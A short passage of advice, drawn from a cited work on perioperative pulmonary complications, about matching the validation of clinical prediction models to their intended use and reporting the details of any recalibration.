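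*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the validation to the intended use. For a model that one hospital will use, tests on local and later patients, along with a silent trial before the predictions influence care, may be enough to show that performance holds up there. Testing at other hospitals is particularly important when the model will be used beyond the hospital that developed it.

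A hospital that recalibrates a model should publish the results from before and after the update, the number of local patients and outcomes used for it, and the suspected cause of the original failure. It should also report any planned change in equipment, coding or treatment, since that could make the original model the better one again.
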